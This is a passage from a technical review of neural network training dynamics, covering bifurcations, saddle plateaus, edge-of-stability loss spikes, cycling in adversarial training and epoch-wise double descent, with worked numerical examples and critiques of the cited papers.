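According to Ribeiro and colleagues, the orthogonal network learned without such a bifurcation because its constraint fixes the size of every eigenvalue. This argument is incomplete because the constraint applies to the weight matrix, not the Jacobian. Their plots also omit the first 300 epochs, when a change could have occurred.

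Their language model is a clearer example of bifurcations without jumps in the learning curve. They trained an LSTM with 800 hidden units on 600 Wikipedia articles to predict the next word. As training progressed, its activity under some constant inputs bifurcated to periodic or chaotic behaviour, but the learning curve was very smooth. These bifurcations may have had little effect on the predictions, because ordinary text never repeats one word indefinitely.

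Ribeiro and colleagues compared plots from selected runs and did not count how often bifurcations and jumps coincided. Their finding is therefore compatible with that of Eisenmann and colleagues, who traced jumps in other networks to bifurcations.

### Spurious memories and forgetting

Bifurcations can also damage what a network has learned. In the Hopfield network of Essex and colleagues, they created spurious memories, stable states that match none of the training patterns. One reason is that the network is symmetric, so the mirror image of every fixed point is also a fixed point. When a saddle-node bifurcation creates a memory, another creates its mirror image, whether or not any pattern matches it. After training on the first set of patterns, three of the network's eight stable states were spurious.

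Essex and colleagues then switched the network to a new set of patterns at time 6,000. At about time 6,065, a memory from the first set merged with a saddle and vanished, and so did its mirror image, a spurious memory. This is catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier knowledge when a network learns a new task.

Because the network had only three units, and therefore three weights, it was possible to draw the entire surface of bifurcation points and watch the weights cross it. The network gained two stable states at about time 48, lost them at about 52, and gained two in different positions at about 79. Anyone who examined it only at times 36 and 56 would have found a single resting state both times and missed the two bifurcations in between.

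### How to tell a slow point from a fixed point

Many of these disagreements arise because the usual numerical methods cannot reliably identify fixed points. One method minimises q, half the squared speed of the activity, but even at a fixed point a computer finds a small number rather than exactly zero. For the ghost in the waiting task, q is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ when T = 100 and 3 × 10⁻¹² when T = 1,000. A search that accepts every point with q below 10⁻⁷ would report the ghost as a fixed point in both cases, and a stricter limit would still fail for a longer wait.

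The other method, which Ribeiro and colleagues used, is to run the network for a long time and see where its activity ends up. This finds stable states and cycles but misses saddles and other unstable structures, so it finds only one of the two fixed points in every saddle-node bifurcation. It can also make a ghost look like a resting state if the run ends before the activity has passed through.

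The Jacobian provides a better test. At a minimum of q, the derivatives of q are zero, which means that

Jᵀ F = 0,

where F is the rate of change of the state. If the activity is still moving, F is not zero, and the equation can hold only if J has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. A fixed point has such an eigenvalue only in special cases, such as at a bifurcation.

The system x′ = x² + r shows the difference. For r = −0.00025, its fixed points are at about ±0.016 and have eigenvalues of about ±0.03. For r = +0.00025, the slowest point is at zero and has an eigenvalue of zero. Dinc and colleagues apply this test to full-rank networks, classifying a slow point as a ghost if one eigenvalue is approximately zero and all the others are negative. Activity then moves in from the sides and leaves slowly in one direction. Other slow points may have positive eigenvalues.

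An eigenvalue close to zero is not conclusive, since it could belong to a fixed point near a bifurcation. Tracing both stable and unstable fixed points and their eigenvalues through training, as Essex and colleagues did, can settle the question. When a stable point and a saddle are about to merge, their critical eigenvalues approach zero from opposite sides, whereas a ghost that forms without a bifurcation has no such pair.

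In some networks one can avoid the numerical difficulty. For rank-one networks, the plot of κ′ against κ shows whether the curve crosses zero. For piecewise-linear networks, the SCYFI search calculates fixed points exactly. Haputhanthri and colleagues used 40-unit networks of the form that SCYFI requires, but they located the slow points by minimising speed. It is therefore unknown whether the second arm that appeared at epoch 800 contained new fixed points, and so whether the hidden event was a bifurcation.

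## Plateaus, spikes and oscillations caused by the training algorithm

The weight dynamics alone can make a loss curve stall, spike or oscillate, even in a feedforward network, which has no activity dynamics. The same mechanisms operate in recurrent networks, so they are the main alternative to a bifurcation of the activity as an explanation for a loss curve's shape.

### Why gradient flow never raises the training loss

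Under gradient flow the weights obey dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). By the chain rule,

dL/dt = ∇L · dθ/dt = −|∇L|² ≤ 0.

The training loss therefore falls until the gradient is zero, at which point the weights stop changing. The weights also cannot cycle, because returning to an earlier point would require the loss to rise back to its earlier value.

The proof requires a differentiable loss. A recurrent network with smooth units has one on any finite sequence, even at a bifurcation of its activity. An upward jump in training loss at a bifurcation, like the one Eisenmann and colleagues found, therefore occurs because the bifurcation makes the loss surface steep and the training algorithm departs from gradient flow, moving the weights to where the loss is higher.

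A recorded loss can rise for several reasons:

- Finite steps can overshoot a minimum and land higher on the other side.
- Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the current one, can carry the weights past a minimum however small the steps are.
- Minibatches are random samples of the training data, and a step that lowers the loss on one sample may raise it on the whole set.
- The objective itself may change, for example when new data arrive or when a second network trains against the first.
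- The recorded loss may not be the one that training minimises. It may be a test loss, or the loss on one subtask of several, as in Hazelden and Shea-Brown's experiment.

Epoch-wise double descent usually concerns test error, which the proof does not constrain. Borkar (2025), in *A Dynamic View of the Double Descent*, describes it as a rise and fall of the training error. In Borkar's model, the loss depends strongly on some weights, which settle quickly, and weakly on others, which settle slowly. This gives two descents. Between them, the weights zigzag across a narrow valley, and the accumulated jitter and sampling noise raise the error. Borkar calls the argument partly rigorous and partly qualitative, and the explanation of the rise is in the qualitative part. The rise is consistent with the proof because the jitter and noise would disappear under gradient flow.

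### Plateaus near a saddle

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, calculated the length of a plateau in a network with two layers of weights and purely linear units. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the task splits into independent modes. Each mode links a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with a strength s, and has one effective weight in each layer, a and b:

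τ a′ = b(s − ab)

τ b′ = a(s − ab)

The prime now means a derivative with respect to training time, and τ is the reciprocal of the learning rate. If a and b start out equal, the learned strength u = ab obeys

τ u′ = 2u(s − u).

While u is small, it grows in proportion to its own size, so progress is slow at first. The time to reach half strength from a starting value u₀ is

t = (τ/2s) ln((s − u₀)/u₀).

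For s = 1, this is about 3.5τ from a starting value of 0.001 and 6.9τ from 0.000001. The climb from 10% to 90% of full strength takes about 2.2τ in both cases. A smaller starting value lengthens the plateau but does not change how steep the drop is.

The plateau comes from a saddle in weight space. At a = b = 0 the gradient is zero, but the loss falls in the direction a = b and rises in the direction a = −b. A network with small initial weights starts near this point and takes time to move away, which produces a plateau without any bifurcation.

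Weaker modes take longer to learn. With u₀ = 0.000001, a mode of strength 0.25 reaches half its final strength at about 25τ, so the loss curve for a task with this mode and one of strength 1 has two separate drops. Saxe and colleagues found similar curves for a network of tanh units on the same task, though they expect the similarity to depend on the problem. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) calls such a sequence of plateaus and drops saddle-to-saddle dynamics and notes that there is still no proof covering the whole of training in deeper networks.

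For the first plateau, Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, extend the calculation to deep networks with smooth units and a single output. The length depends on how many layers start with small weights. Suppose r layers start at a small scale ε and the others at scale 1. The gradient for each small layer contains the product of the other small layers, so its size is about ε^(r−1). To change by an amount comparable to its own size, the layer therefore needs a time of about

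ε / ε^(r−1) = ε^(−(r−2)).

If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the wait becomes 10 times as long with three small layers and 100 times as long with four. With two, the growth is exponential, as in Saxe and colleagues' network, and the wait becomes only about 1.5 times as long. With one, the wait does not depend on ε. The result assumes gradient flow on a squared loss and a target that correlates with the inputs.

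The weights can change considerably during a plateau. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, proved that the directions of the modes line up with those of the target early in training, while the loss stays at its initial value. When the initial scale ρ is small, the time this takes does not depend on ρ, but the loss starts to fall only after a time proportional to ln(1/ρ). Haputhanthri and colleagues also saw hidden changes during a plateau in a recurrent network, but in two-layer linear networks such changes occur without activity dynamics. In very large networks with a continuous range of mode strengths, the separate drops in loss merge into a gradual decline.

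A saddle can even be a good solution that training later leaves. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, Maleknia and Sato (2026) proved that, under certain conditions on the data, training a feedforward network on noisy data almost always ends in an overfitted solution. They conjecture that training passes near-optimal saddles on the way. If so, test error could fall and then rise again while the training loss keeps falling.

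### Spikes and the edge of stability

If one weight is displaced by x from a minimum with curvature λ, the loss is ½λx² and the gradient is λx. A step of gradient descent with learning rate η then replaces x by (1 − ηλ)x. With η = 0.1, x halves at every step if the curvature is 5. At curvature 15, x also halves in size but changes sign each time. The multiplier reaches −1 at curvature 20, and at 21 the size of x grows by 10% per step and the loss by 21%.

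With many weights, the curvatures are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. The largest is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss with only positive curvatures, gradient descent is stable if the sharpness is below 2/η.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found that training pushes the sharpness up to this limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on all the training examples. Below 2/η, the sharpness tended to keep rising, for reasons they could not explain. In one image classifier trained with gradient flow, it rose from 6.3 to about 2,228. With ordinary step sizes, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered at or just above it, a regime they named the edge of stability.

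In a run with η = 0.01, the sharpness threshold was 200. Once the sharpness crossed it, the weights began to oscillate along the direction of greatest curvature. The oscillations were at first too small to affect the loss, which kept falling and spiked only about 215 steps later. Training did not diverge, and the loss decreased over the long run despite short-term rises.

*Edge Flow* (Marion, 2026) models this behaviour as a slowly moving centre plus an oscillation that changes sign at every step. The oscillation grows when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, and a large oscillation pushes the centre towards lower curvature. In the loss ½λx², for example, where x and λ are both weights, the curvature across the valley is λ, which varies along the valley floor. The slope with respect to λ is ½x², so gradient descent leaves λ unchanged when x is zero and lowers it when x oscillates.

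Suppose training starts at λ = 20.5 and x = 0.01, with η = 0.1. The oscillation grows for about 100 steps, and the loss rises from 0.001 to about 5. By the time the oscillation has died out, λ has fallen to about 19.5. In a neural network, the sharpness would then rise again.

The sharpness also keeps rising while the oscillation is still small, so an oscillation that grows slowly at first allows a larger overshoot. When Marion started a small network with a larger oscillation, the sharpness overshot less and the loss spike shrank. Moving the centre in finer steps also suppressed the spike, without changing the threshold.

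Momentum in its standard form, with parameter β, raises the threshold to (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for the common choice β = 0.9.

Adam can also cause spikes because it divides each component of the gradient by a running estimate of that component's recent size. According to *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025), this estimate can keep shrinking after the gradients have started to grow. The effective steps then become too large for the curvature, and the loss spikes.

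Evidence suggests that larger models also train near the edge of stability, but not in every setting. In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined language models with up to 787 million parameters. At saved checkpoints, they replaced the loss with a quadratic approximation, corrected for directions of negative curvature, and simulated further training on it. In one example, the simulation was stable at the actual learning rate but diverged when they raised the rate by 20%. Most checkpoints were close to a stability threshold of this kind. This was not the case at very low learning rates or with small batches, so the edge of stability cannot explain every spike.

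### A flip bifurcation of the weights

Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, treats the edge of stability as a bifurcation of the weight dynamics. A multiplier of −1 is the condition for a flip bifurcation, after which a system may alternate between two states. Whether the alternation is stable depends on a number called the first Lyapunov coefficient. For a single weight it is

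c₁ = (η/6) (3(L‴)²/L″ − L⁗),

where the primes count derivatives of the loss at the minimum. If c₁ is positive, a stable alternation exists for step sizes slightly above the threshold.

The loss L = 10x² − 5x⁴ has a minimum at zero with curvature 20 and a fourth derivative of −120, so c₁ is positive. With η = 0.105, the update is

x → −1.1x + 2.1x³.

Small errors grow until the weight x jumps back and forth between about +0.22 and −0.22. The loss is the same at both points, about 0.46, so the loss curve is flat even though x keeps changing.

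*Product-Stability* (2026), an earlier paper by Gan, established this kind of alternation for a class of losses with one variable. Large networks need a more general treatment because they have more weights than the task requires, and their minima form continuous sets. Moving along such a set does not change the loss, so the multiplier in those directions is exactly 1. Gan separates motion across the set from motion along it. The weights approach a stable alternation across the set if c₁ is positive. They also drift along the set towards lower sharpness, and the alternation dies out if the sharpness falls below 2/η.

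The loss ½(s − ab)² from the linear network is an example. Its minima lie on the curve ab = s, where the sharpness is a² + b². Gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, so weights that start out unequal stay unequal. A finite step multiplies this difference by

1 − η²(s − ab)²,

which is slightly less than 1 as long as a small error remains. While the weights bounce across the valley, they therefore become more equal in size and move towards less sharp minima.

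Gan proves that gradient descent converges from nearby starting points if η is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at a minimum. The theorem assumes that c₁ is positive at that minimum, that the sharpness changes along the set of minima, and that there is a single direction of greatest curvature. Marion's simulation of a convolutional network complicates the last assumption, because three eigenvalues reached the threshold one after another. Gan does not explain why the sharpness rises or why c₁ tends to be positive in practice.

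### When weights can rotate

The alternation at a flip bifurcation differs from the gradual rotation that begins at a Hopf bifurcation, where a complex pair of eigenvalues crosses the stability boundary. Gradient flow on a single loss cannot have a Hopf bifurcation because the Hessian is symmetric, and symmetric matrices have only real eigenvalues. For the same reason, the multipliers 1 − ηλ of gradient descent are real, so they can cross the unit circle only at +1 or −1.

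Momentum can produce complex multipliers. On a quadratic loss, a complex pair has modulus √β, which is about 0.95 for β = 0.9. The weights then circle the minimum as they approach it, and the loss oscillates with shrinking amplitude.

Sustained rotation becomes possible when two sets of weights have different objectives. In the simplest case, one player changes x to lower the product xy and the other changes y to raise it:

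x′ = −y

y′ = x

The Jacobian of this game has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and its eigenvalues are ±i. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017) points out that such a Jacobian need not be symmetric. In continuous time, the players circle the origin at a constant distance, on one of a continuous family of orbits. If both take steps of size η at the same time, the multipliers are 1 ± iη and the players spiral outwards. With η = 0.1, their distance from the origin grows by about 64% in 100 steps.

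Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can reverse this. If each player has a penalty of strength α, the eigenvalues become −α ± i, which lie to the left of the imaginary axis. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, α must exceed about 0.05 to offset the outward motion. Crossing this threshold is not yet a Hopf bifurcation, because a linear system has no limit cycle.

### Hopf bifurcations in adversarial training

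A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator produces artificial data, and the discriminator learns to distinguish them from real data. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces each network to one parameter. Every real data point is 0, the generator always outputs a number θ, and the discriminator multiplies its input by a slope ψ.

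At the equilibrium θ = ψ = 0, the eigenvalues lie on the imaginary axis. The discriminator's slope pushes θ towards 0, but the slope is steepest when θ reaches 0, so θ overshoots. Mescheder and colleagues proved that simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at any learning rate. With alternating updates, the parameters kept circling it. Penalising the discriminator's gradient or adding noise to the data made training converge.

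Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, studied how training shifts from cycling to converging. They trained a very simple GAN on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, using simultaneous updates and a penalty of strength α. As they raised α, a stable cycle shrank and then collapsed to a point between α = 0.4 and 0.6.

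For a version with only two parameters and a step size of 0.2, the calculated transition point is α ≈ 0.269. The nonlinear terms have the sign of a supercritical Hopf bifurcation, in which a stable cycle shrinks onto the equilibrium. The parameter that varies here is the regularisation strength, which the experimenter sets, rather than the stage of training.

The values reported for the two-parameter example, however, don't match its printed objective. They fit a Jacobian with rows (−α, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.5 − α). Its eigenvalues are about 0.25 − α ± 0.43i, so the equilibrium becomes stable at α = 0.25 for very small steps and at about 0.269 for steps of 0.2. The printed objective instead gives −0.5 − α in the bottom right corner, which would make the equilibrium stable without any regularisation. The calculation is good evidence that regularisation can cause a Hopf bifurcation in a two-player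 game, but weaker evidence about standard GANs.

Another example from Grimmer and colleagues, a polynomial game trained by the extragradient method, does not have this problem. The method takes a trial step and then uses the gradient at the point it reaches. As the interaction between the players becomes stronger, a stable cycle shrinks onto the origin. In a differential equation that approximates the method, the Hopf bifurcation occurs at an interaction strength of about 143, while the actual iteration changes at about 165. Finite steps move the boundary, as they did in the two-unit recurrent network.

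### Naming the matrix

A statement that an eigenvalue has crossed a stability boundary is incomplete without specifying the matrix, because explanations of training curves have involved three different matrices.

| Matrix | What it describes | Stability boundary | Complex eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian of the activity | hidden state, with weights fixed | imaginary axis, or unit circle in discrete time | possible |
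| Hessian of the training loss | weights under gradient descent on one loss | 0 for gradient flow; 0 and 2/η for finite steps | impossible |
| Jacobian of a game | weights of players with different objectives | imaginary axis, or unit circle for the update rule | possible |

One training run can cross two of these boundaries at different times. Suppose a linear unit has activity x(t) = wᵗx(0) with x(0) = 1, and the loss is half the squared error after 50 time steps. When the output matches its target, the curvature of the loss is (50w⁴⁹)². With a learning rate of η = 0.01, gradient descent becomes unstable when the curvature exceeds 2/η = 200, at w ≈ 0.975. The activity remains stable until w reaches 1. If the loss spikes at w = 0.98, the Hessian eigenvalue has already crossed its stability boundary, although the activity eigenvalue is only close to its own.

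## Mathematical models of double descent over training time

Gradient flow provably never raises the training loss. *Renormalizable Spectral-Shell Dynamics as the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws* (2025) explains that the test error can still rise because a finite training sample differs from the population it comes from. In linear regression, the test error can fall, rise and fall again within one training run, although the model computes only a weighted sum of its inputs throughout.

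Researchers analysed how error on new data changes during training long before the term "double descent" existed. Chauvin (1990), in *Generalization Dynamics in LMS Trained Linear Networks*, found that a linear network's error on new data can "weave" within a computable range during long training. Baldi and Chauvin, in *Temporal evolution of generalization during learning in linear networks*, showed that the shape of this error curve depends critically on the initial weights and the noise. Under simple assumptions, sufficiently small initial weights give the curve a single minimum, and so one best time to stop training.

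### One U-shaped curve for each feature

*Early Stopping in Deep Networks* (Heckel and Yilmaz, 2020) explained epoch-wise double descent as a sum of U-shaped curves. In its simplest model, the correct output is a weighted sum of several input features plus random noise. Feature i has variance vᵢ and true weight θ\*ᵢ. The noise has variance s², there are n training examples, and the learned weights all start at zero.

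If there are far more examples than features, the weights evolve almost independently. In the limit of small steps, weight i follows

θᵢ(t) = (1 − e^(−rᵢt)) (θ\*ᵢ + δᵢ),

where δᵢ is the error that noise in the training data causes in the fitted weight. The rate rᵢ is the step size multiplied by vᵢ, so the weight of a feature that varies more converges faster.

The feature's contribution to the test error is vᵢ(θ\*ᵢ − θᵢ(t))². Averaged over the noise, this is

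vᵢθ\*ᵢ² e^(−2rᵢt) + (s²/n)(1 − e^(−rᵢt))².

The first term, the bias, falls as the weight approaches its true value, while the second, the variance, rises as the weight fits noise, so their sum is U-shaped. The variance term approaches s²/n regardless of the feature's scale. The weight of a weakly varying feature has a larger estimation error, but it multiplies smaller inputs, and the two effects cancel.

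With S = vᵢθ\*ᵢ² and N = s²/n, the U reaches its minimum value of SN/(S + N) at t = (1/rᵢ) ln(1 + S/N). Features with different rates therefore reach their minima at different times.

### A sum with two descents

Suppose there are ten fast features, each with S = 0.1 and r = 1, and one slow feature with S = 0.6 and r = 0.01. All eleven have N = 0.05. Apart from a constant due to noise in the test data, the test error is

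error(t) = e^(−2t) + 0.5(1 − e^(−t))² + 0.6e^(−0.02t) + 0.05(1 − e^(−0.01t))².

The average training loss, measured from its final value, is 1.5e^(−2t) + 0.65e^(−0.02t).

| Training time | Error from fast features | Error from slow feature | Total test error | Training loss above its final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 2.15 |
| 1.1 | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 4.5 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 1.04 | 0.59 |
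| 18 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

The error from the fast features reaches its minimum at t = ln 3, or about 1.1, when the slow weight has covered only about 1% of its path. The fast weights then absorb noise, which raises the total error faster than the slow weight can lower it. By t = 4.5 the fast weights have almost stopped changing, and the total error falls again as the slow weight keeps improving. From t = 18, the total error is lower than at the first minimum. It reaches about 0.546 near t = 257, then rises slowly to 0.55 as the slow weight also absorbs some noise.

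The two learning rates never change, because the curvature of a quadratic loss is the same everywhere. The weights approach a single stable fixed point throughout, and no eigenvalue crosses a stability boundary. The model also has no activity dynamics.

Heckel and Yilmaz also showed that the hump can be removed by giving each feature its own step size, so that all the U-curves reach their minima together. In the example, this requires a step size about 230 times as large for the slow feature. The test error then falls to 0.38 at t = 1.1 and rises afterwards. No other choice of step sizes and stopping time gives a lower error.

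Their theorem guarantees that the sum of U-curves is close to the true test error if examples greatly outnumber features. But with equal step sizes, the guaranteed accuracy worsens with the fourth power of the ratio between the largest and smallest standard deviations, or by a factor of 10,000 for the example's ratio of 10. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the features differ enough in scale to produce double descent, although the approximation may be much more accurate than the bound guarantees.

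The theorem concerns models with fewer parameters than examples, so Heckel and Yilmaz conclude that epoch-wise double descent does not require an over-parameterised model. This distinguishes it from model-wise double descent.

For a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, they proved only an upper bound on the test error. The bound again combines falling and rising terms, but an upper bound can descend twice even when the error descends only once. The proof also requires the hidden layer's width to grow with the tenth power of the number of examples. In a simulation, the test error did fall, rise and fall again when both layers had the same step size. Making the second layer's step size 80 times smaller removed the rise. The training labels had no added noise, so label noise cannot be the only cause of such a rise.

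### Two critical noise levels

In *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, Stephenson and Lee (2021) looked for the amount of noise that produces a second descent. In their linear model, all features have the same variance in the population, so the model learns some directions slowly only because the training sample happens to vary little along them.

Let x be the variance of the training inputs along one direction, in units of the population variance. The model learns along that direction at a speed proportional to x. If noise of strength σ affected every direction equally, it would eventually add σ/x to the test error, because the test inputs vary equally along all directions. A direction with x = 0.1 would end up with ten times as much noise error as one with x = 1. Since directions with small x are learned last, late training would tend to increase the test error.

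Stephenson and Lee therefore assumed that noise affects only directions in which x is at least 1. The slow directions are informative and free of noise. If q = (1 − γx)ᵗ, where γ is the step size, the error along a fast direction simplifies to

q² + (σ/x)(1 − q)²,

and along a slow direction it is just q². The total is the average over the distribution of x. This is the same sum as before, except that the slow curves only fall. The assumption about the noise is convenient rather than derived from random labelling mistakes, and they leave open which noise model best suits deep networks.

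The analysis gives two critical noise levels. Below the first, the test error falls throughout training. Between the two, it falls, rises and falls again, and is lowest at the end of training. Above the second, it follows the same pattern, but the first minimum is lower than the last, so stopping early is better.

The worked example shows the same pattern when the noise of the fast features varies and the slow feature is unchanged. With the coefficient 0.5 replaced by N, the error has no hump below N ≈ 0.16 and falls until the slow weight itself begins to absorb noise. The second minimum is lower than the first for N between about 0.16 and 1.06, and higher for N above 1.06.

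In Stephenson and Lee's linear model, double descent occurs only if the number of features is close to the number of examples. With far more examples than features, the sample variance is nearly equal in every direction, so no direction is learned much more slowly than the others. In Heckel and Yilmaz's model, the features have different scales in the population, so more data does not remove the difference.

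Stephenson and Lee trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with some wrong labels, and it behaved much like the linear model. At the network's standard width, the hump appeared at about 2.5% wrong labels, and at 10% the first minimum was lower than the second.

They removed the hump in two ways. First, they deleted fine detail from the training images, assuming that the network learns it slowly. They kept only the 100 principal components along which the images varied most, which accounted for 90% of the variance. The hump vanished, but the test error was higher, as one would expect if the deleted features were informative. Second, they saved the network at different stages of training and replaced its last-layer weights with approximate values for what they would be after unlimited training, calculated from a formula. This removed the hump at every noise level they tried,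 from 0% to 40% wrong labels, and on noisy data it also gave a lower test error than ordinary training.

### Fast features that learn from few examples

*Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics* (Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) solves a case in which features affect one another's errors, unlike in Heckel and Yilmaz's regression. A fixed linear teacher model labels random inputs. A linear student model learns from these labels but receives a distorted copy of the inputs, with some directions stronger than others. The numbers of features and examples go to infinity at a fixed ratio, so examples remain scarce relative to features.

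The student's test error depends on only two numbers:

error = ½(1 + Q − 2R).

R measures how well the student's weights align with the teacher's, and Q measures the size of the student's weights. The error rises whenever Q grows by more than twice as much as R, which means the student's weights are growing mostly in wrong directions.

Pezeshki and colleagues used the replica method, an approximation technique from statistical physics, to derive formulas for R and Q with two groups of features. The fast group's share of Q contains a term from the slow group, plausibly because the slow features influence the labels before the student has learned to use them. With few examples, this influence looks like noise, and the fast weights fit it. The fast features could then overfit even if every label were correct.

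Learning speed grows with the square of a feature's strength, so if the two groups have strengths of 1 and 0.01, their learning speeds differ by a factor of 10,000. The paper describes the weaker features as only 100 times slower, which does not match its formula.

Pezeshki and colleagues also show that stopping at time t has nearly the same effect as training to the end with a penalty of strength 1/(ηt) on the squared weights, where η is the step size, so longer training acts like a weaker penalty.

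A permanent penalty can prevent the second descent. With a penalty of strength λ, a weight whose input has variance x reaches only the fraction x/(x + λ) of its unpenalised value. For λ = 0.01, the fraction is 99% for a variance of 1 and about 1% for a variance of 0.0001. The fast features can still overfit, but the slow ones stay almost unused, so the test error follows a single U-shaped curve. With a much stronger penalty, the fast features do not overfit either. A ResNet-18 trained with different amounts of weight decay, the standard form of this penalty, showed the same three patterns. The match is only qualitative, because the linear theory does not predict the network's error.

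Separate time scales also appear in nonlinear networks. According to *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (2025), training and test error in a network with m hidden units first fall together, over times of order 1/m. They separate only over times of order 1. If the initial weights are large enough, the training error goes to zero on this longer time scale. The gap between the two time scales explains why overfitting can start late, but it does not by itself produce a second descent.

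### An additional route in two-layer networks

Olmin and Lindsten (2024), in *Towards Understanding Epoch-wise Double Descent in Two-layer Linear Neural Networks*, asked what a second layer of weights adds. They assumed that the network splits into independent modes, as Saxe and colleagues did in their analysis of plateaus, and that there is enough data for the training inputs to have nearly the same covariance as the population. Under these assumptions, the test error is a sum of curves, one per mode, and no single curve has two descents.

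They showed that double descent in this model requires at least one of the individual curves to have an inflection point, where its bending changes direction, between the earliest and the latest of the curves' minima. If all the curves bent upwards throughout that interval, their sum would too, and a curve that bends upwards has no peak. Such an inflection point does not guarantee double descent.

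With one layer and weights that start at zero, a mode's error is proportional to

(e^(−rt) − ρ)²,

where ρ is the fraction of the final weight that comes from noise. The minimum is at e^(−rt) = ρ and the inflection point at e^(−rt) = ρ/2, which always comes later. A second descent therefore requires the fast mode to pass its inflection point before the slow mode reaches its minimum:

ln(2/ρ₁)/r₁ < ln(1/ρ₂)/r₂.

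For ρ₁ = 0.5 and ρ₂ = 0.8, the fast mode has to learn at least 6.2 times as fast as the slow one.

In a two-layer network with small, balanced initial weights, each mode starts on a plateau. Its error curve may bend downwards at first, with an inflection point before its minimum. Double descent can then also arise if one mode starts to overfit while another is still on its plateau, a mechanism that one-layer models lack.

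The second layer also changes which modes are learned slowly. The rate depends on the variance of the input in a one-layer network, but mainly on the covariance between input and output in a balanced two-layer network, so the latter can learn a feature slowly simply because the feature has little influence on the output.

The following example has five features with equal variance. The weights that best fit the training data are 2 for one feature, whose true weight is 1, and 1 for each of the other four, whose true weights are 0.7. The test error is the sum of the squared differences between the learned and true weights. A one-layer model starts from zero and learns all five weights at the same rate. A two-layer network starts with a strength u of 0.001 in each mode and follows Saxe and colleagues' equation, τu′ = 2u(s − u).

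| Model | Start | First minimum | Peak | Second minimum | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.96 | 0.08 | none | none | 1.36 |
| Two layers | 2.95 | 1.71 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.36 |

Both models fit the same data and converge to the same solution, but only the two-layer network shows double descent. Its strongest mode begins to overfit at about 1.9τ, when the other four have reached only 4% of their final strength. Test error peaks at about 2.5τ and reaches its second minimum at 3.9τ.

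If the modes differ too much, the error of one may dominate the sum and hide the second descent. Olmin and Lindsten therefore used nine copies of one mode and one of the other in their simulations. They did not analyse networks whose modes interact, and they expect interaction could produce further kinds of double descent.

### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) propose the main rival explanation in *Deep Double Descent*. They define the effective model complexity of a training procedure as, roughly, the largest number of examples it can fit with almost no training error. This complexity grows with parameter count and training time, so one quantity could explain both model-wise and epoch-wise double descent.

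Their hypothesis compares this complexity with the number of training examples, n. As *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) restates it, any change that increases complexity lowers the test error if complexity is well below n. Near n, the same change may lower or raise the error. Well above n, it lowers the error again.

The two accounts predict the hump at different times. The complexity account predicts it as the training error approaches zero, while the account based on separate U-curves predicts it when the fast features overfit before the slow ones are learned, whatever the training error. In the worked example, 28% of the eventual reduction in training loss still remains at the peak. The model can never fit all the data, since there are more examples than features and the labels are noisy. Its complexity therefore stays below n, where the hypothesis predicts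 that longer training lowers the test error, yet the test error rises. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because Nakkiran and colleagues proposed it for neural networks rather than linear regression.

The accounts also differ on the role of relative learning speeds. If U-curves at different times cause the hump, aligning them in time should remove it, even if the network still fits all its data by the end. Heckel and Yilmaz removed the hump from two image classifiers by lowering the step size of the later layers. The complexity account gives no obvious reason to expect this result.

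The hypothesis allows the error to fall near n, so it is consistent with Stephenson and Lee's last-layer procedure, whose error has no hump as the number of examples it can fit passes n. Stephenson and Lee call the procedure a counterexample. They also object that the hypothesis predicts double descent at every noise level, but this objection fails for the same reason. Their results do show that complexity alone does not determine whether a hump occurs.

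The interaction between model size and training time gives the complexity account some support. The account implies that a smaller model, trained for longer, can reach the critical point that a larger model reaches sooner. *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports this pattern in networks that generate images. A peak in the plot of test loss against network width appeared only after enough training, then moved towards smaller widths as training continued. To make the same prediction, a theory of separate features would have to explain how width changes the speeds at which features are learned.

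The two accounts are partly compatible. Pezeshki and colleagues found that longer training acts like a weaker penalty, which supports the idea that training time increases complexity. In their model, the increase also reaches some features long before others, a difference that a single number cannot capture. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) still presents the two explanations side by side.

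### Whether two time scales can raise the training error

Borkar's model of fast and slow weights is meant to explain a temporary rise in the training error. Gradient flow cannot produce such a rise, so two time scales are not enough. The rise has to come from finite steps that jitter across a narrow valley, or from noise.

Both can be tested on Borkar's simplest example of a narrow valley, c₁x² + c₂y² with c₁ much larger than c₂. A gradient step of size a multiplies x by 1 − 2ac₁, so the zigzag raises the loss only if ac₁ exceeds 1, and in that case the zigzag grows without limit instead of subsiding.

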